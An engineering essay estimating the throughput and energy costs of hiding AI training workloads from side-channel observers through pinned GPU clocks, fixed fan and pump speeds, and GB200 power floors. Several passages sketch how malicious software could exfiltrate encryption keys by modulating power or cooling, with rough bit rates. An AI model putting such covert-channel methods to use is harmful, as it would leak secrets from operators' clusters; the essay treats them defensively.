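The best public evidence for pre-training on GB200s concerns power limits. Meta projected that a GPU would lose 5% of its performance if its limit fell from 1,200 watts to 1,000, and 12% if it fell to 900. Ardestani and colleagues obtained these figures by simulating training workloads before the hardware arrived. The loss grows faster at lower limits partly because memory bandwidth stays constant down to about 1,000 watts and then falls, reaching a 15% drop at 800 watts.

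In a rough check against a later measurement, the projection appears to be about right, though it slightly overstates the speed lost at the lower power limit. Drawing straight lines between the projected points gives a gain of about 3.6% for raising the limit from 960 watts to 1,020. When Meta made that change on the real cluster, performance improved by 2 to 3%.

Unlike a fixed clock setting, a power limit acts only when the chip would otherwise exceed it, and the clock can still vary while power is below the limit. In the text-generation tests, an H200 drew between 150 and 215 watts under every limit from 280 to 700 watts, and its clock stayed near 1,830 MHz in almost every case. A limit can therefore have almost no effect on the clock in light work but lower it in heavy work. This is bad for security because the clock still depends on the work.

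Even so, the slowdown from a power limit gives some idea of how much a pin would slow the chip. In heavy work, the limit forces the chip down to some clock, and a pin at that clock would slow the heavy work by the same amount. The pin would also slow any lighter work that could have used a faster clock. So the published slowdown for a power limit is roughly the least that the matching pin would cause.

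The matching clock isn't public, but the relation between power and frequency gives a range. If full-load power scales with between the square and the cube of the clock, cutting power from 1,200 watts to 1,000 lowers the clock by 6 to 9%, and cutting it to 900 watts lowers the clock by 9 to 13%. The projected losses of 5% and 12% would then be roughly proportional to the reduction in clock, as they were on the A100s.

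The reference cluster starts from 1,020 watts, so the measured gain of 2 to 3% is the more useful figure. It implies that fixing every GPU at the clock a typical one reaches on 960 watts would reduce speed by at least 2 to 3%. It is unclear whether the slowest GPUs could hold that clock.

### Is pinning nearly free?

In principle, fixing every GPU in a synchronous job at the clock speed of the slowest one should save electricity with almost no loss of training speed, because the faster GPUs already have to wait for the slowest.

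Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Lit Silicon*, tested a very similar case on servers with eight AMD MI300X GPUs. All eight had identical work, but the hotter ones ran at lower clocks, and the fastest and slowest clocks they compared differed by about 6%. The cooler GPUs reached each exchange of data first and had to wait for the hotter ones. The software overlapped communication with computation, and a communication program still occupies part of the chip while it waits for its partners. This slowed the cooler GPUs' other calculations, so they lost much of their advantage before the end of the step.

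The researchers then lowered the power limits of the faster GPUs until all eight ran at the same pace. Average power fell by 4% and throughput hardly changed. They used power limits instead of fixed clocks, but both methods serve to bring the GPUs' clock speeds into line, so the result is good evidence for the argument on a single server.

In the same experiment, giving the power saved on the fast GPUs to the slow ones raised throughput by about 3% with no increase in total power. Also taking power from the server's underused CPUs raised the gain to 4%, and to 6% in the best case. Fixing clocks at the slowest chip's present speed gives up the chance to make these gains.

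But an operator can combine the two by giving slow chips a higher power limit than the rest, which lets them hold a higher common clock. The reference cluster has room for this, because its GPUs run at 1,020 watts and the maker allows 1,200. The fast chips would draw less power than before and the slow ones more. This makes each chip's power draw slightly more distinctive, but that is a minor drawback because chips already differ in the power they need for the same work.

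The argument is weaker for a whole cluster because the slowest GPU may be extremely slow. Golden and colleagues report average clocks ranging from about 945 MHz to 1,980 MHz across 286,212 H100s in Meta's fleet, all showing 100% utilisation. Pinning every GPU at 945 MHz would run the fastest ones at less than half their present speed.

That range exaggerates the problem. A reading of 100% utilisation means only that some program was always running on the GPU, so the GPUs at 1,980 MHz may have had light work and might not hold that clock in training. The slowest GPUs may have been overheating or short of power. The fleet also ran many jobs, and no single job had to wait for all 286,212 GPUs. The distribution is good evidence that a few GPUs run very slowly, but it doesn't show what clock a healthy, well-cooled cluster could hold.

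Running the same program on every chip gives a better idea of how much their speeds differ. Sinha and colleagues ran matrix multiplication on five clusters, including almost all of the 27,648 V100s in Summit, then the world's second-ranked supercomputer. Speeds typically varied by about 8%, excluding outliers, and some GPUs took 1.5 times as long as the median. Water cooling narrowed the range of temperatures, but the range of speeds stayed about as wide. In the more recent tests at the German centre, hotter A100s were slower on air cooling, while temperature made no visible difference to the speed of water-cooled H100s.

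Slack also weakens the argument, because a slow GPU in a lightly loaded pipeline stage may delay the job much less than expected from its clock. Setting every GPU to that clock could slow the job much more, because the heavily loaded stages would slow down too.

A fixed clock can also slow lighter work. On default settings, even the slowest GPU speeds up when the load is lighter. In the H200 tests, heavy matrix multiplication ran at 1,500 to 1,600 MHz under a 600-watt limit, while light operations ran at close to 1,980 MHz. A fixed clock has to be low enough for the heavy operations, and it holds the light ones to the same speed. Most light operations are probably limited by memory anyway, but any that depend on the clock will take longer.

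Pinning the clocks therefore gives up very little speed when the chips are well matched and the operator pins them at the slowest chip's natural clock. On a real cluster, the loss depends on how slow a GPU the operator is willing to set the clock for.

### Choosing the pin

Suppose the operator leaves out the slowest fraction $q$ of the GPUs and pins the rest at $c(q)$, the highest clock that all of them can hold. If throughput is proportional to the number of GPUs and to their clock, then

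$$T(q) = (1-q)\,c(q).$$

Leaving out more GPUs allows a higher fixed clock but shrinks the cluster. Leaving out another 1% of the GPUs is worthwhile only if it raises the fixed clock by more than about 1%.

This rule makes extreme cases easy to decide. If one GPU in 83,000 can hold only 945 MHz and all the others can hold at least 1,200 MHz, the operator should remove it, because that raises the pin by 27% and gives up only about a thousandth of a percent of the cluster. On Summit, however, 9% of the GPUs were 6 to 7% slower than the fastest. Removing them would give up 9% of the machine for a gain of at most 7%, so it would be better to keep them and accept a lower pin. The case for keeping the slow GPUs is stronger still on Longhorn, a smaller cluster in the same study, where 18% were that slow.

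Between these extremes, the answer depends on the shape of the distribution. Assume that the clocks the GPUs can hold follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5%. Two sources support that figure. The measure of variation that Sinha and colleagues use covers about 5.4 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so their 8% corresponds to 1.5%. Ujeniya and colleagues measure the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles, which covers 3.3 standard deviations, so their figure of just under 5% gives the same answer. For the 83,000 GPUs of the reference cluster, the results are:

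| Share left out | GPUs left out | Clock the rest can hold | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| 0.1% | 83 | 95.4% | 95.3% |
| 0.5% | 415 | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| 1% | 830 | 96.5% | 95.5% |
| 2% | 1,660 | 96.9% | 95.0% |
| 5% | 4,150 | 97.5% | 92.7% |

Clocks are given as percentages of the average GPU's clock, and throughput as a percentage of what the full cluster would achieve if every GPU ran at that average. The best choice is to leave out about 0.54% of the GPUs, or 450 of them, but throughput changes very little near that point. Leaving out only 83 GPUs gets most of the benefit.

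A synchronous job without slack would run at the same speed if its clocks were not fixed, because its slowest GPU could not run any faster. The operator would also have the same reason to leave out the slowest GPUs. These throughputs are therefore not losses against default settings.

The layout of the machine may matter more than the exact value of $q$. The reference cluster uses very fast links to connect its GPUs in groups of 72. If a job needs complete groups and the 83 slowest GPUs are scattered at random, leaving them out would break up about 80 groups and idle about 5,800 GPUs, or 7% of the cluster. In that case, replacing the slow chips or giving them more power would be better. An operator who already needs spare machines to cover breakdowns can use the groups that contain slow GPUs.

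Finding the right clock should be fairly easy, because each chip behaves consistently. On Summit, the typical GPU's speed varied by only 0.12% between runs. An operator can run the heaviest available workload on every GPU until temperatures settle, then record the clock each one holds. Ujeniya and colleagues use runs of at least ten minutes and repeat them every two weeks, which would also catch chips that deteriorate.

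The fixed clock speed also needs a safety margin for hot weather, ageing and workloads heavier than the test. When Golden and colleagues ran a matrix multiplication repeatedly, software temperature limits accounted for 76% of the changes in clock speed, so a speed that holds in a cool data hall may drop in a warm one. An occasional drop could be acceptable when the aim is to save energy, but not when it is security, because a clock that slows only during heavy work reveals information about that work.

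Suppose the operator of the reference cluster leaves out the slowest 0.1% of GPUs and takes a 2% margin. The fixed clock is then 6.5% below the average GPU's clock. If the slowest remaining GPUs already set the job's pace, the job loses only the 2% margin. If slack had completely hidden their delays, the job was running at the average GPU's pace and loses the full 6.5%. Where computing takes up 55 to 80% of each step, throughput falls by about 1% in the first case and 5% in the second.

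A loss of 3% is a reasonable central estimate, and it agrees with the loss of at least 2 to 3% implied by Meta's measurements between 960 and 1,020 watts. A job that overlaps nearly all its communication with computation could lose up to 6.5%, and a careful operator who gives slow chips extra power might lose almost nothing. The 2% margin is an assumption, and nobody appears to have published a measurement of it.

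### Power still follows the work

Giving up this 3% keeps the clock steady but not the power draw, as the V100 tests illustrate. A chemistry simulation that mostly waited for memory ran at a constant 1,530 MHz, the maximum clock, and the typical GPU drew no more than 180 watts. Matrix multiplication pushed the same model of chip to its 300-watt limit at clocks of only 1,300 to 1,440 MHz. If the operator had fixed the clock at 1,300 MHz for both jobs, their power draw would still have clearly differed.

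The power swing within each training step also remains. Fixing the clock at a lower speed shrinks it somewhat by reducing the peak. At 1,290 MHz, the A100s' average power was 13% lower, and a similar reduction in the swing would make little difference to someone watching a site's meter. Heat rises and falls with power, so automatically controlled fans would still speed up and slow down with the work.

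## Fixed fan speeds and the limits of air cooling

Fixing the fans stops the noise from following the work, but it takes energy, because a fan needs much more power to turn slightly faster. Airflow rises in proportion to speed. The pressure needed to push the air through a server rises with the square of the airflow, and the power is proportional to airflow times pressure. This gives the fan law,

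$$P = P_0\left(\frac{n}{n_0}\right)^3,$$

where $P_0$ is the power at speed $n_0$. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) uses the same cube for variable-speed fans in H100 servers. Holding fans at 80% of full speed instead of 60% moves a third more air and multiplies their power by $(0.8/0.6)^3 \approx 2.4$. Running them at full speed multiplies it by 4.6.

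A fan that spends half its time at 50% speed and half at 70% uses 8% more energy than one that stays at 60%. But the chips presumably needed the extra air when the fan ran at 70%, so a fixed speed would have to be 70%, which uses 47% more energy than letting the speed vary.

### The fans' share of a server's power

Published figures for the fans' share differ by a factor of four. *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) puts it at nearly 25% of the power that a data centre reserves for a server with eight A100s. *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (Afzal, Li and Panzlaff, 2026) reports a measured share of 6% on servers with eight A40s or A100s running a mixture of jobs.

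The fan law can explain most of the difference, because reserved power has to allow for fans at full speed. Fans that take a quarter of the A100 server's 6.5 kW rating at full speed would draw about 1,600 watts. At 60% speed they would draw 350 watts, which is 6% of the highest total that Patel and colleagues measured, 5.7 kW. The close match is partly luck, since the servers were different. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) also suggests that fans use a small share of the power in normal use. In its GPU servers, the GPUs, CPUs and power supplies used about seven-eighths of the power, and the fans shared the rest with memory, storage and networking.

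In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured a median draw of 7.9 kW from an air-cooled server with eight H100s while it trained a Llama model. If the fans used 6% of that, they would draw about 475 watts. If they were running at 60% speed, fixing them at 80% would add 650 watts, or 8% of the server's power.

That increase also raises the site's peak demand, even if the fixed speed is chosen for the hottest day. Automatic fans would reach that speed on that day only in the worst-cooled servers, while fixed fans run at it in every server. Patel and colleagues suggest reserving up to 800 watts less for each A100 server, since none of their workloads came near the rated power, and using the freed power to install more servers. Fans fixed at 80% could use about 480 of those watts, which means fewer GPUs where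 the power supply limits the size of the cluster.

### Choosing the speed

The safe fixed fan speed is the one that the worst-cooled GPU needs on the hottest day under the heaviest load, but it wastes energy for the rest of the year. In *TAPAS*, Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft data centres with tens of thousands of GPUs and found that the temperature of the air entering the servers varies with the weather. The cooling system keeps this air above about 18 °C in cold weather, and the air gets warmer once the outdoor temperature passes 15 °C.

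Suppose a GPU must stay below 80 °C. Air at 18 °C leaves room for a 62 °C rise, while air at 30 °C leaves room for only 50 °C. If the rise is inversely proportional to the airflow, the warmer air has to flow 1.24 times as fast, which takes 1.9 times the fan power. The real factor is probably higher, because part of the temperature rise occurs inside the chip and its heat sink, where more air doesn't help.

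Air also reaches some GPUs better than others. Stojkovic and colleagues found differences of up to 10 °C between GPUs in one server doing the same work, and of more than 20 °C among over 3,000 heavily loaded GPUs in one data centre. A fan speed that protects the hottest GPU overcools the others. *Evolution of the energy efficiency of LHCb's real-time processing (2021)*, from a particle physics experiment, describes a server whose fans used 390 watts because some data-acquisition cards shed heat poorly. The GPUs beside those cards got more air than they needed.

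An operator can avoid some of the waste without revealing anything about the workload. Each server can have its own fixed fan speed, based on its position and its hottest GPU. The speeds can also change with the season or the outdoor temperature, which an eavesdropper can look up. They should not follow the temperature of the air entering the servers, because that depends partly on the workload. On a 35 °C day, a heavy load across the data centre made the air entering one server about 2 °C warmer than a light load did.

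Fixed clocks help as well. In the test on four A100s, lowering the clock by 8.5% cut average GPU power by 13%. If the airflow could fall by 13% too, the fans would need a third less power.

Fixing the fans may require new firmware, since Patel and colleagues found that servers offer no software control for the trade-off between fan speed and power. Some machines do allow it. *The L-CSC cluster* (Rohr, Neškovic and Lindenstruth, 2018) describes locking the fans of a GPU supercomputer, built from ordinary commercial servers, during a search for its most efficient settings. The best fan speed under heavy load was 40%. Above that, fan power rose more steeply, and below it, the GPUs ran hotter and so drew more power. The cluster used 275-watt GPUs, so the 40% figure should not be applied to H100 servers.

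Noise is a lesser drawback of fixed fan speeds. NVIDIA's *Sound Mitigation* rates its eight-GPU H100 server at 98.7 decibels with the fans at 80%, and a row of 32 servers at almost 114. US workplace guidance limits unprotected exposure to 15 minutes a day at 100 decibels. Technicians already need ear protection near these machines, but fans on automatic control slow down when the workload is light.

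### Fans that run too slowly

A lower fixed fan speed saves energy but lets some GPUs overheat. GPUs start to slow down at about 85 °C, which can delay the whole job and makes pinned clock speeds vary with the workload again.

Go, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, found uneven cooling in a cluster of 32 H200s. Air flowed through each server from front to back, so the rear GPUs received air that the front ones had already warmed. The rear GPUs ran up to 27% hotter, throttled more and became stragglers. The imbalance lasted throughout each training run, with no clear periods of cooling. In a second cluster that used AMD MI250s, temperatures differed by 5 to 10 °C even between the two halves of a single GPU package.

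They tried to work around the heat by grouping hot and cool GPUs into separate pipeline stages, which improved training efficiency by up to 2%. Also giving the cool stages more of the model's layers raised the gain to 4% for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The same change made GPT-3 training 7% less efficient, because the model's layers did not divide as finely and the stages became too uneven. Uneven cooling therefore probably reduced this cluster's training efficiency by at least a few percent in some jobs, presumably with the fans under automatic control. Fixing the fans at a lower speed would increase the loss.

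Air-cooled GPUs don't always overheat. When Go and colleagues gave the MI250s more data to process at a time, the GPUs ran out of memory before they reached their thermal limits. But a 5% loss of training speed costs far more than the electricity for faster fans, so an operator who has to guess is better off setting the fans too fast than too slow.

### Air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers compared

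Liquid cooling replaces most of the cooling that fans provide. *Cooling Matters* (Latif, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) compared an air-cooled server with a liquid-cooled one, each with eight H100s. Over eight training workloads, the air-cooled server drew 6.2 kW on average and the liquid-cooled one drew 5.2 kW.

The GPUs account for only 148 watts of the 980-watt gap, or 15%. Transistors leak a little current even when they aren't switching, and they leak more when hot. Both sets of GPUs did the same work at nearly the same speed, so lower leakage probably explains most of the 148 watts.

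Fans probably explain most of the rest, but the researchers didn't measure them separately. The air-cooled server had eight fans and the other had four, and the two also had different CPUs. Readings taken while the servers were idle help to narrow it down:

| Difference between the two servers | Idle | Fine-tuning language models |
|---|---|---|
| Whole server | 390 W | 1,170 W |
| GPUs | not reported | 160 W |
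| Everything else | up to 390 W | 1,010 W |

At least 620 watts of the gap outside the GPUs appeared only under load, when the fans had to speed up. The remaining 390 watts could come from the CPUs, the fans' minimum speed or other parts. If the CPUs behaved similarly under load, the extra fan power was between 620 and 1,010 watts, which is 53 to 86% of the gap.

This suggests that fans take 10% or more of an air-cooled H100 server's power, compared with 6% for the older servers. Fixing their speed doesn't necessarily add more power than it does in the older servers, because fans that already draw more are probably running faster. If the fans at full speed take a quarter of the H100 server's rated power (10.2 kW), as they do in the A100 server, they need about 1,300 watts at 80% speed. Fixing them at that speed would add 830 watts if they now use 475 watts, or 500 watts if they now use 800.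 That is 6 to 11% of the 7.9 kW the server draws in training, so 8% is a fair central estimate.

Cooler chips use less power, which offsets a little of what the faster fans add. In the stress test, the liquid-cooled GPUs ran at 41 to 50 °C and the air-cooled ones at 54 to 72 °C, a difference of about 17 °C between the midpoints. Dividing the 148 watts by that difference gives 8 or 9 watts per degree for a whole server. Raising fan speed from 60% to 80% might cool the GPUs by 10 °C, which would offset roughly 85 of the 650 or so watts that the fans add.

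The effect on speed is less clear. The liquid-cooled GPUs were 17% faster in the stress test, but in real training they did only 0.3% more calculations per second, and the runs were 1.4% shorter on average. Latif and colleagues attribute the stress-test result to cooler chips holding higher clocks. The GPUs needed less cooling in the fine-tuning runs, where the air-cooled ones averaged 460 to 490 watts each, well below their 700-watt rating. Large pre-training jobs push the chips harder, so heat could slow them by more than 1.4%, but one server of each kind is too few to estimate by how much.

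### Fans in liquid-cooled racks

Air-cooled servers are no longer the norm in the largest clusters. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) puts the limit of viable air cooling at about 35 kW per rack, and a rack of 72 GB300s, the successor to the GB200, draws more than 120 kW. The limit isn't sharp. The racks that held the 7.9 kW server each contain five such machines, about 40 kW in all, but their water-cooled doors take the heat out of the exhaust air.

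The power plan that Ardestani and colleagues describe for the reference cluster allows 289 watts for the fans inside a rack of 36 GB200s, or 0.5% of about 56 kW. It allows another 1,585 watts for the liquid-to-air cooling units beside the rack. Both figures are planning allowances rather than measurements.

Fixing only the small fans would therefore use very little extra power, but the larger ones beside them would still speed up and slow down with the heat, so the operator has to fix both. Suppose the fixed speed is set for the hottest day and automatic control would average three-quarters of that speed, the same ratio as 60% to 80%. The fans and cooling units would then average about 790 watts per rack under automatic control and 1,874 watts at the fixed speed. Over roughly 2,300 racks, the difference is 2.5 megawatts, or 1.7% of the site's power budget.

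This is probably too high, because some of the cooling units' power presumably drives pumps, and the fans may already run near the planned speed when the GPUs are busy. The planned peak wouldn't rise, but the margin for hot weather is already small. Meta's cooling demand peaks in summer and can briefly exceed the original estimate.

Running the cooling units at their maximum would waste much more power. *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) models the fans of a rack cooling unit for airflows between 0.28 and 1.2 cubic metres per second. If their power follows the cube law over that whole range, the fans use almost 80 times as much power at the highest airflow as at the lowest.

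### Pumps and building fans

NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes the newer Rubin generation as entirely liquid-cooled, with "no fans anywhere in the system". The coolant can enter at up to 45 °C and leaves about 10 °C warmer. Distribution units circulate it through dry coolers, which are large outdoor radiators that release the heat into the air. In some climates, chillers may still have to run for perhaps 1% of the year.

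Replacing server fans with liquid cooling removes the acoustic channel through the fans and the cost of running them at a fixed speed. But pumps and dry coolers can still change speed with the heat, and outdoor equipment may be easier to listen to than a fan in a locked hall.

Pumps would reveal much less than server fans, because coolant smooths out short changes. The liquid-cooled H100 server's circuit held about 16 litres, which takes roughly 65 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C. If the server's power dips by 1.5 kW for one second, the coolant's temperature changes by about 0.02 °C. A pump controller is unlikely to react to that, so pump speeds would not show the rhythm of individual training steps. They could still show a job stopping for ten minutes.

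Software inside the cluster, perhaps on only one host, could exploit this by slowing the job for minutes at a time. At one bit every ten minutes, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than two days to send, but model weights would take far too long. Whether to fix the pumps and building fans therefore depends on whether the operator is worried about small secrets such as keys.

The cube law also applies to ordinary centrifugal pumps, so running them too fast wastes a lot of power. As with server fans, the operator can set pump speed by the outdoor temperature instead of the heat load.

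In an air-cooled building, the air handlers must supply more air than the servers draw in, or hot exhaust flows back to the intakes and warms every server in the aisle. Servers with fixed fan speeds draw in a constant amount, which simplifies part of the cooling because the air handlers can run at a constant speed too. But they must supply a third more air than if the server fans ran at 60%, which by the cube law more than doubles the air handlers' fan power.

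Even when server fans run at a fixed speed, the heat reaching the cooling plant varies. At 80% fan speed, an H100 server moves about half a cubic metre of air per second. The air leaves about 13 °C warmer than it entered when the server draws 7.9 kW, but only 3 °C warmer when it idles at 1.9 kW. Slow changes in the workload therefore show up outside the building in any chiller or outdoor fan that responds to that temperature, unless the GPUs give off nearly the same heat whether they are busy or not.

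## Power floors and the energy they burn

Fixed clocks and fans leave a GPU's power draw and heat following its work, and a power floor steadies both. On the GB200, the operator loads a profile of settings into each GPU, and the firmware then controls the power through every stage of a job:

1. When work starts, power climbs no faster than the programmed ramp-up rate, and the GPU runs below full speed until the climb is over.
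2. During training, power varies freely above the floor. Whenever it would drop below, the GPU burns enough extra energy to stay at the floor.
3. When work stops, the GPU stays at the floor for the length of the stop delay, in case the work resumes.
4. If the delay runs out, power falls at the programmed ramp-down rate until the GPU is idle.

Choukse and colleagues tested these stages on real GB200s, with the floor set at 65% of TDP and an artificial load that switched between high and low power. The firmware reads hardware counters and acts through the GPU's own power controller, so it can apply and release the floor very quickly.

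NVIDIA's manual for nvidia-smi, a command-line tool for managing GPUs, defines the power floor as a percentage of the maximum power of a whole module, which includes the GPU, a CPU and other parts. The firmware can apply a lower, secondary floor while the GPU is busy and switch to the main one only when average power drops. It can also derive the floor from a moving average of recent power draw. Both options save energy and might still satisfy a grid operator, but they make the power draw depend on the work again, so a security profile should turn them off.

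The operator also has to prevent software on the machine from changing the profile. Changing the settings requires administrator rights, according to NVIDIA's programming reference *Power Smoothing Information*. An attacker who gained those rights on a host could send data through its GPUs' power draw by switching the floor on and off while the GPUs were idle.

The circuitry that burns the energy wears out with use, and each GPU has a counter for the percentage of its life that remains. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years of service, but add that only use in real training will show whether it is. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use. Oracle was justifying its decision to write its own software instead, but it also runs these machines at scale. Wear depends on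 how often the feature operates and how much energy it burns, so a high floor that never switches off wears out the circuitry about as fast as possible. Operators should plan for the circuitry to fail before the GPU does.

### The waste during training

If $P(t)$ is the power a GPU would draw without a floor and $F$ is the floor, the wasted energy is

$$W = \int \max\bigl(0,\ F - P(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

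Take a GPU that runs at full TDP for 87% of each step and at 20% of TDP for the other 13%, while it exchanges results. Without a floor, its average draw is

$$0.87 \times 1 + 0.13 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

of TDP. A floor at 90% adds $0.13 \times (0.9 - 0.2) = 0.091$, so the GPU uses $0.091/0.896 \approx 10.2\%$ more energy.

Choukse and colleagues simulated a 90% floor on power readings from a real training job and found that it used 10.5% extra energy. The close agreement with the two-level example is weaker evidence than it looks, because many combinations of the example's two free numbers, the depth of the dips and their share of the time, give the same answer. The result does show that the real job's dips were equivalent to spending about 13% of the time at near-idle power. The readings came from racks of H100s, not GB200s, and the deepest dips were about 22 seconds apart. A job that overlaps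 more of its communication with computing would waste less energy.

Kimpson and colleagues' model of training power has shallower but longer dips, and a 90% floor adds 4 to 10% to energy use. The simulated result is therefore near the top of the plausible range, although a job with long pauses and deep dips could exceed it.

Raising the floor by one watt costs one extra joule for every second that the GPU would have spent below it. In the two-level example, that time is always 13% of the step, so the waste rises in a straight line:

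| Floor (% of TDP) | Swing that remains (% of TDP) | Extra GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 4.4% |
| 65% | 35% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 10.2% |
| 100% | 0% | 11.6% |

Real training also includes lighter operations that draw intermediate amounts of power. As the floor rises past those levels, power draw would otherwise be below it for more of each training step, so each watt added to the floor burns more extra energy. Still, an operator who has already accepted a floor of 65% can remove most of the remaining power swing with a few percent more energy.

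If the 1,020-watt limit is counted as full power, the 90% floor adds about 93 watts per GPU on the reference cluster, or 7.7 megawatts in all. Cooling and losses in the building's electrical equipment add to that. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a review by Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), assumes that a facility uses 1.1 to 1.2 times as much energy as its computing equipment, which would bring the total to between 8.5 and 9.2 megawatts. The ratio may be higher for the reference cluster because its cooling is air-assisted.

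### When the site has no spare power

The floor raises a GPU's average draw, which is what matters for the circuit breakers, from about 914 watts to 1,007. Meta's power plan for the cluster left a mean margin of about 100 watts per GPU at the main switchboards, which would just cover the increase. But Ardestani and colleagues report that 13% of the switchboards had less than 50 kilowatts to spare, or roughly 30 watts per GPU, and raising the power limit from 960 watts to 1,020 has probably used some of that. The plan also discounts each rack's power by about 10%, on the assumption that its components rarely all peak together. A floor makes that assumption less safe because it keeps the GPUs' power draw from dipping.

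If the operator had to bring average power back down to 914 watts, a 90% floor would mean lowering the power limit to about 926 watts. Based on Meta's projections, this would slow training by about 6%, but those projections run slightly high, so the true figure may be nearer 4%. A power shortage at only a few switchboards could slow the whole job by that much.

At a site without spare power, the speed lost to a power floor could matter more than the energy the floor burns. Pinning the clock offsets part of the problem by lowering the power that the GPUs draw at full load.

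The floor may also slow the GPUs slightly in other ways. Choukse and colleagues proposed it partly to avoid the slowdown that software smoothing causes, but they rate both methods only "medium" for performance and give no percentage for the floor. Chips that never idle between bursts of work also run hotter, so an operator who fixes the clocks should test what speed each chip can sustain with the floor on.

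### The variation that remains

The GB200's firmware accepts a power floor of at most 90% of TDP. The chip can also exceed its TDP for about 50 milliseconds at a time, as long as its average over a second stays within the rating. The limit on these brief peaks can't be set below 110% of TDP. A GPU's power can therefore still vary between 90% and 110% of TDP, and Choukse and colleagues say the feature cannot remove this variation of 20% of TDP.

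Rack power supplies are usually designed to absorb the brief peaks, so the site's meter would mostly register the lower half of that range. On the reference cluster, 10% of full power is still 8.5 megawatts when all the GPUs change their power draw together, which is easy to measure. Choukse and colleagues conclude that the GB200's power floor alone can't keep a 100-megawatt job within a 10-megawatt limit.

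The floor does make an eavesdropper wait longer. The time needed to detect a steady rhythm in random noise is inversely proportional to the square of the rhythm's size. In Kimpson and colleagues' model, a 90% floor shrinks the swing from 30% of full power to 10%, so an eavesdropper needs about nine times as many readings. Five minutes of readings were enough to detect a run with no floor, which suggests about 45 minutes with one. Training steps of uneven length would lengthen the wait, but a large pre-training run lasts for weeks.

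For a covert channel, the benefit depends on how well the attacker can measure. Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel is

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the bandwidth and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Without a floor, malicious software could swing the GPUs between 20 and 100% of TDP. The floor shrinks that swing to an eighth, and so $S$ to a sixty-fourth. If the signal was only as strong as the noise, the capacity falls by 98%. If it was 10,000 times as strong, as it might be for someone with a good meter on the supply line, the capacity falls by only 45%.

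The operator could close the gap by lowering the peak, pinning the clocks at a speed where the heaviest work draws about 90% of TDP and setting the floor at the same level. The GPU would then draw almost constant power apart from its brief peaks. The waste would be 11.6%, as in the table's last row, measured against a GPU with the same low clock. Meta's cluster already runs its GPUs at 85% of the maker's maximum, so the floor could in principle match their peak without slowing them further. It is unclear whether lowering the power limit also lowers the ceiling from which the firmware calculates the floor. If it does, a 10% gap remains.

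The power drawn by other equipment also varies with the workload. GPUs take more than 70% of the power in Meta's racks, and the floor covers at most the module they share with a CPU, so it doesn't cover network switches and adapters.

### Idle time between jobs

Holding a power floor wastes 7.7 megawatts while the reference cluster trains and 59 megawatts while it is idle, assuming it idles at 20% of full power. The floor therefore wastes almost as much energy in one idle hour as in eight hours of training. Mughees and colleagues put idle power at 20 to 25% of the maximum, so the 59 megawatt figure is, if anything, slightly high.

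The table shows the average waste when the operator never lets the floor drop, whatever the reason for the stop:

| Share of time idle | Average extra power | Extra GPU energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.7 MW | 10% |
| 5% | 10.3 MW | 14% |
| 10% | 12.9 MW | 18% |
| 20% | 18.0 MW | 28% |

Grid operators have no reason to want this, because they care about how fast the load changes, and a slow ramp down to idle suits them. But an eavesdropper can learn things from the ramp, such as when a run failed or finished, and malicious software could send data by crashing the job at chosen times.

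The stop delay allows a compromise. Suppose a job stops eight times a day, for ten minutes on average, and the lengths of the stops follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$. A delay of $D$ hides every stop shorter than $D$. The share that outlasts it is $e^{-D/m}$, and the average time spent burning energy per stop is $m(1 - e^{-D/m})$. On the reference cluster, that gives:

| Stop delay | Stops still visible | Average extra power from short stops | Energy burned before a long empty period |
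|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 0.3 MW | 1 MWh |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 2.1 MW | 10 MWh |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 3.1 MW | 30 MWh |
| 60 minutes | 0.2% | 3.3 MW | 59 MWh |

The number and length of the stops are assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. A delay several times as long as a typical stop covers nearly all the stops, and lengthening it further changes little because the GPUs resume work before it ends. The floor burns the most energy when a cluster has no work at all. Holding it through an empty day would burn about 1,400 megawatt-hours, whereas a 30-minute delay would burn 30 and then let the power fall.

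A fixed delay only postpones the evidence of a long stop, since an eavesdropper who knows the delay can subtract it. The operator could instead choose a new random delay for each stop. Unlike random clocks, this doesn't slow the job, because the delay applies only when no job is running.

A power floor can even save training time where the grid operator limits ramps. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) note in *EasyRider*, a Stanford paper, that a fast gas turbine may change its output by only 10 to 20 megawatts a minute. At that pace, the reference cluster would take 3 to 7 minutes to climb from idle to full power and would lose up to half the work it could have done in that time. Eight such restarts a day would reduce the cluster's output by 1 to 2%. Holding the floor through short stops avoids nearly all of these restarts. Under a looser ramp limit, such as the 10% of rated power per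 second that Jensen and colleagues assume in their tests, the climb takes about eight seconds and the saving is negligible.

A power floor can't work on a GPU that has lost power or is restarting, so the failure of a whole rack will still show in the site's power draw. NVIDIA specifies the stop delay in milliseconds, and it is unclear whether the firmware accepts one as long as half an hour. If it doesn't, the operator would have to fill the time with ordinary computation. Useful work would be better, because a site that always has a queue of less urgent jobs can keep its GPUs busy through the empty hours and waste very little of the energy.

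### Smoothing in software

Software can also fill the dips in power by running dummy calculations on the GPU whenever the training job leaves it idle. Three companies have described such systems. All use about as much energy as a hardware floor at the same level and also slow the training job.

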